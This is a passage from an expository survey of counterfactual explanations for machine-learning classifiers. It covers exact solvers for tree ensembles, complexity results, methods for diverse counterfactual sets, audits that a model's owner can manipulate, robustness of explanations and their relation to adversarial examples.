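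Much of the later work deals with ensembles of decision trees. A tree compares one feature with a threshold at each split and sends the input left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds a score. The ensemble combines the scores of many trees. Its output doesn't change when a feature moves between two neighbouring thresholds, so gradients are useless, but an exact search has only finitely many regions to consider. If the lender's trees split income only at 0.5 and 1.5, the program has to choose among three intervals. The nearest point in each interval is the original value if it lies inside, and otherwise the edge closest to it.

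*Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* presents OCEAN, which uses a mixed-integer solver to choose the counterfactual's path through each tree. OCEAN has a yes-or-no variable for each level of each tree, which sets whether the counterfactual goes left or right there. For 100 trees with five levels of splits, it needs 500 of these variables, although the trees can contain up to 3,100 splits. Constraints ensure that the counterfactual reaches exactly one leaf in each tree and that a single set of feature values produces all the chosen turns.

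The table compares OCEAN with MACE and with feature tweaking, a heuristic that tries alternative paths through each tree. Each forest had 100 trees. Each entry covers 20 original inputs and gives the average time per explanation and, for the first two methods, the total L1 distance as a multiple of the minimum.

| Dataset | Feature tweaking | MACE | OCEAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 3.0 s, 15.9 times | 20.6 s, 1.1 times | 1.2 s |
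| Credit card default | 29.4 s, 10.2 times | 41.3 s, 1.2 times | 1.3 s |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 22.7 s, 4.5 times | 15.8 s, 1.0 times | 0.5 s |
| German credit | 16.3 s, 4.8 times | 19.0 s, 1.0 times | 1.2 s |
| Online news | 10.1 s, 31.7 times | over 900 s | 3.0 s |
| Phishing | 11.0 s, 1.4 times | over 900 s | 0.5 s |
| Spam | none found | over 900 s | 2.7 s |
| Student performance | none found | over 900 s | 1.1 s |

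The heuristic was slower and much less accurate than the exact search. On the credit card data, the changes it proposed were on average ten times as large as necessary.

Khouna and colleagues developed CPCF, an exact method that uses constraint programming. The solver keeps a list of possible intervals for each feature and removes those that conflict with the rest of the problem. They tested it on ten datasets. For forests whose trees contribute probabilities, its median time ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds, compared with 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for OCEAN. Much of the difference is time spent setting up the problem, which the 2021 figures leave out, and the solving times were similar.

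MaxSAT was usually the fastest method when each tree cast a single vote instead. A MaxSAT solver must satisfy some logical clauses but can break others for a penalty, which here is the distance. MACE was fastest in only one of 3,380 comparisons.

Unlike heuristics, CPCF and OCEAN can also provide a lower bound on the minimum distance if they run out of time. They return it with the best counterfactual found so far, so the user knows how much nearer a better one could be.

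### Which models make the problem hard

These running times are surprisingly short given how hard the problem is in theory. A problem is solvable in polynomial time if an algorithm can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

Artelt and colleagues collected the known results on the computational complexity of finding a nearest counterfactual. The problem takes polynomial time for linear classifiers, single decision trees and monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature never lowers the result. It is NP-hard for neural networks with the common ReLU activation function, for graph neural networks, for ensembles of trees and even for ensembles of linear classifiers.

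The difficulty of the search can depend as much on the distance as on the model. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier assigns an input to the class most common among the k training examples closest to it. With continuous features, finding the nearest counterfactual for this classifier takes polynomial time under Euclidean distance but is NP-hard under L1. With yes-or-no features, it is always NP-hard.

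Finding the closest counterfactual is easy for a linear classifier with yes-or-no features if every flip adds the same distance. A program can flip the feature that raises the score most, then the next, and stop at the threshold. When flips add different distances, as with Russell's weights, the task becomes a version of the knapsack problem (choosing among items of different value and weight), which is NP-hard. This is one reason to use an integer solver even for a linear model.

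Unless P = NP, even getting close to the minimum can take more than polynomial time. Earlier work showed that for ReLU networks with n neurons, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an L1 distance within a factor of roughly ln n of the minimum. Artelt and colleagues prove a stronger result for the penalised objective with yes-or-no features. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, ensembles of trees and nearest-neighbour models, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value within a factor of 2^p(n) of the minimum, where n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial.

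The factor can be this enormous because the objective includes the miss. The proofs start from 3-SAT, an NP-hard logic puzzle. One can build a model that reaches the target only on inputs that solve a given puzzle. With a tiny weight on distance, the minimum of the objective is almost zero if the puzzle has a solution, while the miss keeps it well above zero if it doesn't. Even a very crude approximation would therefore be enough to decide whether a solution exists. The difficulty is thus in reaching the target at all, and the theorem doesn't imply that valid counterfactuals are typically that far from the nearest one.

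All these results concern the worst case, and most assume discrete features. Artelt and colleagues say that continuous features remain largely unexplored, so for many gradient methods nobody knows how close the counterfactuals they find are to the minimum distance. They suggest that it may be reasonable to accept a counterfactual that is good enough. OCEAN and CPCF show that this compromise is often unnecessary for tree ensembles of ordinary size.

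### The nearest change and the smallest set of changes

Ignatiev and colleagues don't use distance. They look for a subset-minimal change, meaning that altering a set of features can change the class but altering only some of them can't. This is close to the rule Martens and Provost used for words on a web page. In the lender's original two-feature model, debt and income each form such a set on their own. The nearest counterfactual under Euclidean distance, (1.2, −0.6), changes both features, so it is not subset-minimal.

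The search starts with every feature free to change. For each feature in turn, a solver checks whether the class could still change if that feature kept its original value, and if so, the program fixes it there. This takes one solver call per feature, although each call may be slow. The set of features left free depends on the order in which they are checked. It isn't always the smallest possible set, because the search may settle on two features when a different one would suffice alone. Like L0 distance, the method ignores how large the changes are.

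An explanation can cover more than one input if a second pass finds which unchanged features must keep their values to guarantee the new class. For example, a toy classifier gives class 1 when the first two features are both 1 or the third is 1, so the input (1, 0, 0) is in class 0. Changing the second feature to 1 guarantees class 1 as long as the first stays at 1, whatever the third is.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested this on 3,755 predictions. For tree ensembles, the explanations took 2.1 seconds to find on average and changed two features, and 58% of the features could take any value without affecting the new class. Listing every closest point, with distance measured as the number of features changed, took at least 52 seconds on average, and 428 cases hit the five-minute limit. For neural networks, only 17% of the features could take any value without affecting the new class. Those networks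 had at most 1,121 trainable parameters, so the running times are weak evidence of how long large networks would take.

### Text and language models

The problem with categorical features is much worse for text. Words are discrete, so a gradient step ends between them, and the nearest real word may not change the class. There are also too many possible edits to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 20-word review has about a million variants that differ in one word and 475 billion that differ in two. Many programs swap words that are likely to affect the class and test the model after each swap. This can find a valid counterfactual but can't establish that it is the nearest.

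Asking a language model what would have changed its own answer is much easier than searching for the nearest text that changes it. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether the replies are accurate. They used small tables, each with fewer than 2,000 possible rows, and wrote the rows as sentences. In one task, the model read a person's age and education and predicted whether they earned more than $50,000. The other two tasks concerned house prices and heart disease. The researchers asked the model about every possible row to find the true nearest counterfactual. They then asked it to revise each input so that its prediction would change, and tested the revision in a new conversation.

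When not told to keep the change small, the seven models usually gave valid counterfactuals that were much farther from the original input than necessary. OpenAI's o3 gave a valid counterfactual every time, but overshot the nearest one by 16%, 42% and 50% of the full span of the three datasets. When the revised house had to cost more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest possible house in 46% of cases. Across all models and datasets, only 2.9% of the answers were a nearest counterfactual.

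When Mayne and colleagues asked models for the smallest change and explained how they would measure it, most edits were too small to change the prediction. On the income data, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. o3's valid answers were now within about 2% of the minimum, but only around 40% of its answers were valid. The share of exact matches rose to 14.9% on average, and no model passed 32% on any dataset.

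A likely cause of the failures is that the models didn't predict their own behaviour. In 30 reasoning traces from a DeepSeek model, Mayne and colleagues found no explicit attempt to do so, and the model often wrote as if some other system had made the prediction. Telling it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. An unstable boundary doesn't explain the failures, because when the income question was reworded 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under every wording. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain them either, at least for the best models, since o3 always picked the closest of four points in a separate test.

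An exhaustive search would have done better, since trying all 1,920 inputs in the income data always finds the nearest counterfactual. Trying every input is impossible for ordinary text, so researchers can check whether an edit to a real sentence is valid and how large it is, but not whether a smaller edit would have worked.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) ran such checks on ten open models with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters, using film reviews and pairs of sentences in which one may or may not follow from the other. Each doubling in model size was associated with a 12-percentage-point rise in the share of edits that changed the model's own prediction. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance, but they also required the edit to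 be minimal. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how well newer ones do.

When Kalyvas and colleagues asked the model to name the reasons for its prediction before editing the text, the edits were smaller and fell more often on words that human annotators had marked as evidence, but they changed the prediction less often.

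## Several minima and diverse sets of counterfactuals

A gradient search can stop at a local minimum while a nearer counterfactual exists elsewhere, which is a failure for someone who wants only the nearest one. But if the model gives the target output at several local minima, each is a valid counterfactual, and together they can show a person several ways to reverse the decision.

### Where several minima come from

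The lender's linear model has only one minimum. With squared error on the logit and squared Euclidean distance, the objective has the shape of a bowl, so for a given λ every search that converges ends at the same point. At a large λ this is practically (1.2, −0.6), and starting again from somewhere else changes nothing. Russell makes the same observation about linear classifiers in general, since their objective is convex for every λ. (L1 distance can still produce ties. If income had the same weight in the logit as debt, every way of splitting 2.5 units of change between the two would be equally near.)

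A model with two features might approve anyone whose first feature is at least 3 or whose second is at least 4. An applicant at (0, 0) could then get approval by moving to (3, 0) or (0, 4). The second point is further away, but no small move improves it, because lowering the second feature loses the approval and any other move adds distance. The search therefore has two local minima, one for each way of meeting the rule. A neural network can learn similar alternatives, which give its decision boundary corners or bends that produce several local minima.

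Some local minima aren't counterfactuals. For example, the score may reach a local peak that is still below the target. A program therefore has to check every minimum before it offers any to a person.

### Random restarts

Wachter and colleagues start each run from different random values of x′. They keep the result with the lowest objective as the counterfactual and suggest using the other minima as a diverse set. They think several explanations may often help more than the single closest one, which might depend on a fact the person can't change.

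Suppose the two-route model's score is the larger of two numbers, the first feature minus 3 and the second feature minus 4, and the model approves scores of 0 or above. At (2, 1) these numbers are −1 and −3, so a search that starts there raises the first feature to increase the score. The distance term pulls the second feature back to 0, and the search ends at (3, 0). At (1, 3) the numbers are −2 and −1, so a search that starts there raises the second feature instead and ends at (0, 4).

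Restarts don't guarantee that the search will return different counterfactuals or find every minimum. Ten runs on this model give at most two different counterfactuals, and may all give the same one. If a random start has a 10% chance of leading to a particular minimum, ten independent starts all miss it 35% of the time. The minima can also be at very different distances from the original input. Here (0, 4) is a third further away than (3, 0), but if the second route required a value of 40, (0, 40) would still be a local minimum and the search could still return it. The 2017 results list one counterfactual per person for each distance function, so they don't show how varied the other minima were.

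### A joint objective

DiCE, the method of Mothilal and colleagues, searches for k counterfactuals at once and includes their diversity in the objective. It chooses c₁, …, c_k to minimise

(1/k) Σ loss(f(c_i), y′) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(c_i, x) − λ₂ det(K).

The first two terms are the average prediction loss and the average distance from the original input. The third subtracts the determinant of a table of similarities, K, whose entry for a pair of counterfactuals is

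K_ij = 1 / (1 + dist(c_i, c_j)).

A counterfactual has a similarity of 1 with itself, and the similarity of two different ones falls towards 0 as they move apart. For two counterfactuals with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². The points (3, 0) and (0, 4) have an L1 distance of 7, so s is 1/8 and the determinant is 0.984. The points (3, 0) and (3.1, 0) are 0.1 apart, so the determinant is 0.174, and for two identical points it is 0.

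Mothilal and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1 after trying a range of values. The table applies those weights to pairs of counterfactuals for the applicant at (0, 0), with L1 distance and a prediction loss of 0 for every point.

| Pair | Average distance from the applicant | Determinant | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) twice | 3 | 0 | 1.50 |
| (3, 0) and (3.1, 0) | 3.05 | 0.174 | 1.35 |
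| (3, 0) and (4, 0) | 3.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| (3, 0) and (0, 4) | 3.5 | 0.984 | 0.77 |

The pair with two different routes has the lowest objective only because the second route is nearly as short as the first. If the second feature had to reach 6 instead of 4, the pair (3, 0) and (0, 6) would have an objective of 1.26. The pair (3, 0) and (4, 0) would then have a lower objective, even though it amounts to the same advice twice. The determinant cannot exceed 1, and two points one unit apart already give a determinant of 0.75, so the term mainly discourages near-duplicates and offers little reward for finding a distant alternative.

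Adding a near-duplicate reduces the determinant by a much larger fraction than it reduces the average distance between pairs. Adding (3.1, 0) to the set of (3, 0) and (0, 4) cuts the determinant from 0.984 to 0.171, while the average distance falls only from 7 to 4.7.

### How DiCE compared with restarts

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on small neural networks trained on four datasets, which covered income, loans from the online lender LendingClub, German credit records and reoffending (the COMPAS data). They used 500 test cases from each dataset and asked for up to ten counterfactuals per case. One baseline repeated the search from random starting points, and another used the joint objective without its diversity term.

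DiCE found unique, valid counterfactuals nearly 100% of the time on every dataset. How well restarts perform depends heavily on the data. They did as well as DiCE on the LendingClub data, but when asked for ten counterfactuals on the reoffending data, they mostly returned duplicates or invalid points. No baseline found more than six counterfactuals for any case in that dataset, which has only one numerical feature.

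To measure diversity, Mothilal and colleagues averaged the distance between every pair of counterfactuals in a set, separately for numerical and categorical features. They also counted how many features differed within each pair. On the LendingClub data, the average distance for numerical features was up to eleven times as large for DiCE as for the baselines. But DiCE's counterfactuals lay further from the original input. For categorical features, the loss of proximity was at most about 30%.

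A diverse set of counterfactuals isn't necessarily useful. One person in the income data was a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education who worked 45 hours a week in a service job. The model predicted that her income was $50,000 or less. DiCE generated the following four alternatives.

- She has a master's degree, is 65 and married, and is a man.
- She has a doctorate, is 34 and is self-employed.
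- She has a white-collar job, works 33 hours a week, and is 47 and married.
- She has been to professional school, works 57 hours a week and is married.

The first three require her to be at least twelve years older, and the first also changes her sex. In the same data, nearly 80% of DiCE's counterfactuals changed the level of education. More than a third of those were infeasible, mostly because they gave someone a higher degree without making them older. Mothilal and colleagues removed such cases afterwards, using rules that a user can supply.

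They also tested how well a set of counterfactuals conveys the model's behaviour nearby. As a stand-in for a person, they used a nearest-neighbour classifier that knew only the original input and its counterfactuals, and gave any new input the class of the closest one. They compared its guesses with the model's own outputs at 1,000 random points near the original input. With four counterfactuals per case on the income data, the guesses had an F1 score of 0.44 for the wanted class, against 0.19 for LIME. (F1 combines the share of positive guesses that are right with the share of positives found, and its maximum is 1.)

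That result is stronger evidence for using counterfactuals than for making them diverse. Sets found by random restarts, and sets found without the diversity term in the objective, scored about as well as DiCE's on three of the four datasets. Scores also rose so quickly with the number of counterfactuals that Mothilal and colleagues thought two might be enough to give a reasonable idea of the area around the input.

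### Forbidding changes already used

Restarts can't produce variety when there is only one minimum, so Russell changes the problem after each answer. An integer solver finds the first explanation, which is guaranteed to be the nearest counterfactual for a linear classifier. The program then forbids the changes in that explanation and solves again. If a feature's value changed from one number to another, the feature must now keep its original value or switch to a code such as "missing". If a feature switched to a code, it can't switch to that code again. The program adds these constraints one at a time and drops any that would leave no solution. It stops when an explanation repeats the previous one.

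For the lender's applicant at (0, 1), the nearest counterfactual under L1 distance cuts debt to −1.5. With debt held at its original value, the nearest counterfactual raises income to 3.33. Fixing income as well would leave no solution, so the program drops that constraint, gets the same answer again and stops. The applicant has two separate options, although the original objective had one minimum.

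The result depends on the first answer being sparse. Under Euclidean distance, the first counterfactual, (1.2, −0.6), changes both features. If the program freezes income first, it can't also freeze debt, so the next answer cuts only debt. The program then stops without finding the counterfactual that raises only income.

On the law-school data, the first student's predicted grade was above average. Russell's program gave three changes that would each have put it below average: an LSAT score of 33.9 instead of 39, a grade average of 2.5 instead of 3.1, or a change of race. The fifth student got only one explanation, an LSAT score of 36.4 instead of 18.3, because no other change was enough without it. Russell considers this an advantage because the program doesn't list variations on a change the student has to make anyway.

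The lists were much longer on the FICO credit data. Two similar applicants rated "bad" received nine and eight explanations. The first explanation for each changed two or three features, while the last changed eleven and thirteen. Russell explains that a group of large changes can bring the applicant almost to the boundary, and those changes then stay in every later explanation while minor features vary. Russell recommends showing people only the start of the list, but this can leave out simple explanations. The fifth explanation for each applicant changed only one feature, the average number of months in their credit file. It had to rise from 78 to 298 for one applicant and from 37 to 352 (more than 29 years) for the other.

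Mothilal and colleagues compared DiCE with Russell's procedure on linear models. Russell's procedure found at most four counterfactuals for any case in the reoffending data. DiCE's sets were more diverse on all the datasets, and on the income and LendingClub data they were also nearer to the original input. This is probably because Russell's program uses the easiest changes first, so its later explanations need harder ones. Unlike DiCE, however, Russell's program is guaranteed to find the nearest possible counterfactual first.

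### Sampling in proportion to a reward

*CounterFlowNet* (Furman, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search with a neural network that samples counterfactuals, with better ones more likely. The network starts from the original input, picks a feature, picks a new value for it, and repeats until it chooses to stop. Users can block changes to particular features, or changes in a particular direction, without retraining the network.

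Training aims to make the probability of each counterfactual proportional to its reward. The reward is the product of four factors, for validity, proximity, plausibility and sparsity, each raised to an exponent between 0 and 1 that sets its importance. The proximity factor is e^(−distance), and the sparsity factor shrinks with every changed feature after the first.

In the two-route example, (3, 0) and (0, 4) each change one feature, so if they are equally plausible, they differ only in proximity. If they were the only candidates, the network would produce (3, 0) about 73% of the time and (0, 4) about 27%. Halving the exponent on proximity would change these figures to 62% and 38%. A search for the lowest objective value would return (3, 0) every time.

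The last step can reduce that variety. After sampling many candidates, the program discards the invalid ones and keeps those with the highest rewards, requiring only that they not be identical. Suppose the first feature can change in steps of 0.1. The points (3.1, 0), (3.2, 0) through (3.9, 0) all have higher rewards than (0, 4). If the sample contains enough of them, a list of five will include only the first route.

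The step that discards invalid candidates is necessary because the validity factor doesn't fall to zero at the decision boundary. If the model gives a candidate a 40% chance of being in the wanted class and a 60% chance of being in the original one, its validity factor is still nearly 0.8.

Furman and colleagues compared their network with DiCE and two other methods on five datasets. The table shows the results for census data on income. Lower values are better in the first two columns, and higher values are better in the last.

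| Method | Distance in numerical features | Change in categorical features | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE (k-d tree version) | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| C-CHVAE | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| DiCoFlex | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| CounterFlowNet | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

C-CHVAE and DiCoFlex use neural networks that learn to generate realistic data. This version of DiCE looks up real cases in the training data instead of minimising the joint objective, so its entry does not test the determinant.

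DiCoFlex had the most diverse sets and also the largest changes. CounterFlowNet's sets were more diverse than DiCE's and had smaller numerical changes, though it changed categorical features more. CounterFlowNet still had a trade-off between diversity and proximity, since raising the exponent on proximity made its sets less diverse.

### Different meanings of diversity

These methods aim for different kinds of diversity. Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023) reviewed 33 methods in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* and distinguished diversity in feature values, in actions and in the criteria the counterfactuals satisfy. The lender's applicant at (0, 1) illustrates how these kinds differ.

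- **Feature values:** debts of −1.5 and −4 are far apart, so a set containing both scores well on distance. But both tell the applicant to cut debt.
- **Actions:** cutting debt to −1.5 and raising income to 3.33 are different things to do.
- **Criteria:** the point (1.2, −0.6) is nearer, at 2 units, but changes two features. Cutting debt alone takes 2.5 units and changes one. The applicant can choose between a smaller change and a simpler one.

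Laugel and colleagues classify 24 of the 33 methods, including DiCE, as aiming for diversity in feature values. They doubt that this meets any need users have expressed, except when a developer wants to explore the decision boundary while debugging a model. Otherwise they regard it as a substitute for diversity in actions. They classify Russell's method as aiming for diversity in actions, along with methods that take explanations from different branches of a decision tree.

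Laugel and colleagues argue for diversity because a program that doesn't know a person's preferences can offer several options and let the person choose. This works only if the person can see how the options differ. Most people can compare a debt cut with a pay rise, but few could tell that one option lies in a denser region of the training data than another. They therefore think diversity in criteria is useful mainly when the criteria concern the user, such as which features the user can change.

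They also separate methods that build diversity into the search from those that rely on randomness, such as random restarts. Random methods may produce varied sets, but nothing prevents the results from being almost the same. Even in methods with a diversity term, asking for more counterfactuals often adds redundant ones. Mothilal and colleagues warn that a longer list may also make choosing harder.

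A diverse set of counterfactuals can be further from the original input on average than the nearest counterfactual alone. For the lender's applicant, the nearest is 2 units away under Euclidean distance, so no set can have an average distance below 2. Offering both the debt cut and the pay rise raises the average to 2.9. This increase matters less than it may seem, because a person needs to act on only one of the options, and adding the pay rise doesn't make the debt cut any harder. The person does lose out if the program moves or drops the nearest counterfactual to make the set more varied, which can happen with a joint objective such as DiCE's.

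### Who chooses what the person sees

Having several valid counterfactuals also gives power to whoever chooses which ones to show. DiCE found four for an African-American woman whom the model predicted would reoffend. One changed only her race, to Caucasian. Two others removed all ten of her prior offences and changed either her sex or her race. The last reduced her prior offences from ten to nine and the charge from a felony to a misdemeanour. An operator who showed her only the last one would say nothing false about the model, but would hide the evidence that her race affected its prediction.

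The choice of method offers a similar opportunity. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) notes that even very similar methods can produce counterfactuals that change features in significantly different ways, and that no method is best overall. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) cites a paper on this problem, *Disagreement amongst Counterfactual Explanations: how transparency can be misleading* (Brughmans, Melis and Martens, 2024).

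An organisation can even steer the result without changing its stated criteria, by changing how it combines them. Laugel and colleagues tested two criteria, closeness to the original input and the density of the data around the counterfactual. They combined them as a weighted sum, as the closest point above a minimum density, and as the densest point within a maximum distance, and also used each criterion alone. On both datasets, the resulting counterfactuals fell in different regions.

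One reply is to fix the procedure in advance and apply it to everyone. Mothilal and colleagues use the same weights for every case, partly because it seemed problematic to give people explanations produced with different settings. An exact solver leaves even less to choose, because once the distance function is fixed, the only choice is between ties. A fixed procedure prevents an operator from picking a convenient answer for a particular person, but the operator may still have picked a convenient distance function. Russell noted that the distance function in the 2017 law-school experiment penalised changes to race so heavily that a slightly weaker racial bias might never have shown up.

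Another approach is to pool the results of several methods, as Stefanowski and co-workers did. Their program then keeps only the Pareto front, which consists of the counterfactuals for which no other candidate is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If the front is still too large, the program constructs an ideal counterfactual from the best value found for each criterion and selects the counterfactual on the front closest to it.

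Pooling makes it harder for any one method to determine the answer, but the filter can remove options that people want. Suppose the criteria are Euclidean distance and the number of features changed. For the lender's applicant, the debt cut and the pay rise each change one feature, but the debt cut is 2.5 units away and the pay rise 3.33. The filter therefore drops the pay rise, although it may be the only realistic option for an applicant with no savings. It keeps the debt cut and (1.2, −0.6). To choose between those two, someone has to decide how much distance an extra changed feature is worth.

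Showing the whole set avoids having to choose among the counterfactuals, at least when the list is short. It also makes bias easier to spot, as Russell's lists for the law students did. But the set can only include counterfactuals that the search found, and the model's owner may have influenced which ones it found too.

### Searches that a model's owner can manipulate

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained neural networks to exploit local minima. They imagined a lender that wants to favour men while passing an audit. The auditor runs a counterfactual search on refused men and women and checks that the average change needed is about the same size for both groups. To favour men, the lender makes a tiny change to their data before running the search for them. In one illustration, adding half a year to a man's age led to a much easier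 counterfactual.

To build such a model, Slack and colleagues first trained the network together with a small fixed change, δ, so that adding δ to a favoured person's data brought that person close to approval. They then continued training so that searches from the unaltered data would give both groups similar distances and searches from the favoured group's altered data would end much nearer, while keeping the network accurate. The resulting model has a distant local minimum where searches from the original input stop, and a nearer one that searches from the altered input reach.

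The experiments covered four search methods, including the 2017 method and DiCE, on German credit records and data about violent crime in US communities. Adding δ cut the distance from the unaltered data to the favoured group's counterfactuals by a factor of between 1.8 and 20.1. The effect was largest for the 2017 method on the crime data, where the average distance fell from 35.3 to 1.8. Without δ, the gap between the groups was small in most cases. The manipulated networks were at most about three percentage points less accurate than normal ones.

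Slack and colleagues found three defences that helped. The auditor can add random noise to the starting point, search over fewer features, or require a smaller model. Noise was the most effective of the starting strategies they tried and almost removed the advantage, but the network trained against it was also less accurate. Shrinking the model also reduced accuracy, while using fewer features had little effect on it.

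The trick also depends on the search failing to find the nearest counterfactual. The point 1.8 units from the unaltered input is a valid counterfactual for that input too, so an exact search from there would find one at most 1.8 units away. Slack and colleagues therefore call for methods with optimality guarantees. Such guarantees are practical for the linear models and tree ensembles that exact solvers can handle, but much less so for large neural networks.

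### When the nearest counterfactual jumps

An exact search keeps the distance stable, but the advice can still change abruptly. In the two-route model, an applicant at (0, 0.9) is 3 units from approval through the first feature and 3.1 through the second. For an applicant at (0, 1.1), those distances are 3 and 2.9. The distance to the nearest counterfactual differs by only 0.1 between the two applicants, but the advice switches from covering only the first feature to covering only the second.

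Leofante and Potyka (2023), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, prove that no method that returns only the nearest counterfactual can avoid such jumps for every model. Their example is a class that fills a circle. An input just to the right of the centre has its nearest counterfactual on the right edge, and one just to the left has it on the left edge. However close together the two inputs are, their counterfactuals are a diameter apart.

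Linear models don't have this problem under Euclidean distance. If the lender's applicant moves from (0, 1) to (0.1, 1), the nearest counterfactual moves only from (1.2, −0.6) to about (1.26, −0.55). Russell's two similar credit applicants also received largely similar lists. Russell considered this similarity important for people whose data change slowly over time.

As a remedy, Leofante and Potyka propose returning every counterfactual whose distance from the input is within a tolerance ε of the smallest possible. If the input then moves by less than ε/2 without changing class, the counterfactual that used to be nearest will remain in the set. Suppose the input moves by m. The old counterfactual is now at most m further away, and the new smallest distance is at most m shorter than the old one. The old counterfactual's distance therefore exceeds the new smallest distance by at most 2m, which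 is less than ε.

With a tolerance of 0.5, both applicants in the two-route model would hear about both features. The guarantee is weaker for counterfactuals other than the nearest, because one at the edge of the tolerance can drop out of the set after an arbitrarily small change to the input.

With continuous features, the full set is usually infinite and consists mostly of near-duplicates. Leofante and Potyka therefore approximate it in four steps.

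1. Take the real cases in the data that the model puts in the other class, and sort them by distance from the original input.
2. Keep the nearest ones, for example the first 50 or 1,000.
3. Go through these in order, keeping a case only if it lies in a sufficiently different direction from those already kept.
4. Search along the straight line from the original input to each remaining case, halving the interval repeatedly, to find a counterfactual close to the boundary.

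They compared this method with DiCE by running each on an input and on a slightly altered copy. They then measured how far each counterfactual in the two resulting sets was from its closest match in the other set. Each method could return at most five counterfactuals. The table gives the average L1 distances for two of their five datasets, one on diabetes and one on the popularity of online news.

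| Dataset and method | Distance from the original input | Diversity | Difference after the input changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, Leofante and Potyka | 1.13 | 1.39 | 0.21 |
| Diabetes, DiCE | 1.83 | 1.32 | 0.33 |
| News, Leofante and Potyka | 2.70 | 3.45 | 0.88 |
| News, DiCE | 3.59 | 1.91 | 1.73 |

The method's sets changed less than DiCE's and were nearer to the original input, although DiCE's were more diverse on the credit and spam datasets. The method was also far faster, taking 0.02 seconds on the diabetes data compared with 73 for DiCE. Some of DiCE's instability may come from its random starting points, which can change the result even when the input stays the same.

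Skipping the fourth step made the diabetes sets more diverse, at 1.71, but raised the average distance to 1.38. The difference after the input changed stayed almost the same, at 0.22, so the extra diversity did not make these explanations more stable.

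## Adversarial examples, implausible inputs and changed models

Someone who wants to fool a classifier can run the same search as someone who wants to explain it. An adversarial example is an input that resembles a real one but that the classifier gets wrong, usually because an attacker has made a small, deliberate change. A well-known example is a model turtle that an image classifier labels a rifle. Freiesleben (2020) notes in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that the same penalised objective serves both to explain a classifier and to fool it.

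Freiesleben imagines a bank whose online loan form asks how many pets the applicant has. A refused applicant might learn from a counterfactual explanation that she would have got the loan with a higher salary and one fewer outstanding loan. In an adversarial attack, she might claim two more pets than she owns, which the bank probably won't check.

### How similar the results are

DeepFool is a standard attack that moves the input along the gradient until the class changes. For a linear score, it needs only one step, which is given by the projection formula with a target score of 0. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that the attack and the search for an explanation then end at the same point. For the lender's applicant at (0, 1), DeepFool returns (1.2, −0.6), the nearest counterfactual under Euclidean distance.

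The two methods can end at different points on a neural network because its score isn't linear. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared them on networks trained on the COMPAS reoffending data and the Adult census data. For each case they ranked the features by how each method changed them, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives the average correlations.

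| Search for an explanation | Attack | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 objective | Carlini and Wagner | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 2017 objective | DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 2017 objective | Natural adversarial examples | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| C-CHVAE | Carlini and Wagner | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| C-CHVAE | DeepFool | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| C-CHVAE | Natural adversarial examples | 1.00 | 0.98 |

C-CHVAE and the "natural adversarial examples" attack both search only among inputs that a generative neural network can produce. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that they solve the same problem if they use the same generative network and every feature can change. The other three methods work directly on the features. The results therefore depend much more on the technique than on whether the user wants to explain the model or attack it.

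The high correlations for the 2017 objective also depend on the Euclidean distance used in all the experiments. With L1 distance, the explanation for the lender's applicant changes only debt, while DeepFool still changes both features.

### What separates an explanation from an attack

According to Freiesleben, Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name" in 2017, but saw two differences. Attacks on images use distance functions that favour many tiny changes, whereas an explanation should change few features. The altered images also tend to be unrealistic, so they don't describe a possible world, let alone the closest one.

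*Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) argues that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. As Freiesleben reports their argument, a badly chosen distance function makes an explanation less relevant, but it is still an explanation. Browne and Swift also point out that attacks work in real-world settings, so adversarial inputs needn't be impossible. They think the difference lies in what the features mean. A person can understand "your income would have had to be £15,000 higher", but can't make sense of a list of brightness changes to hundreds of pixels. They conclude that satisfactory explanations of deep networks will require ways to interpret the networks' internal layers.

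Freiesleben objects that researchers now attack classifiers of tabular data too, and that some methods give meaningful counterfactuals for images without using any higher-level concepts from inside the network. Freiesleben argues instead that an adversarial example must be an input that the model classifies wrongly, while a counterfactual may be classified rightly or wrongly. A perfect classifier of handwritten digits would therefore have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. A search could still turn a 3 into the most similar image that the classifier calls a 9, which would explain what distinguishes the two digits, but the classifier would be correct because the image really would be a 9.

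Freiesleben adds a lesser difference, that finding the nearest point matters more for an explanation than for an attack. An attack still works if it changes the input slightly more than necessary, but an explanation that does so can mislead, for instance by including a change of gender that had no effect on the decision.

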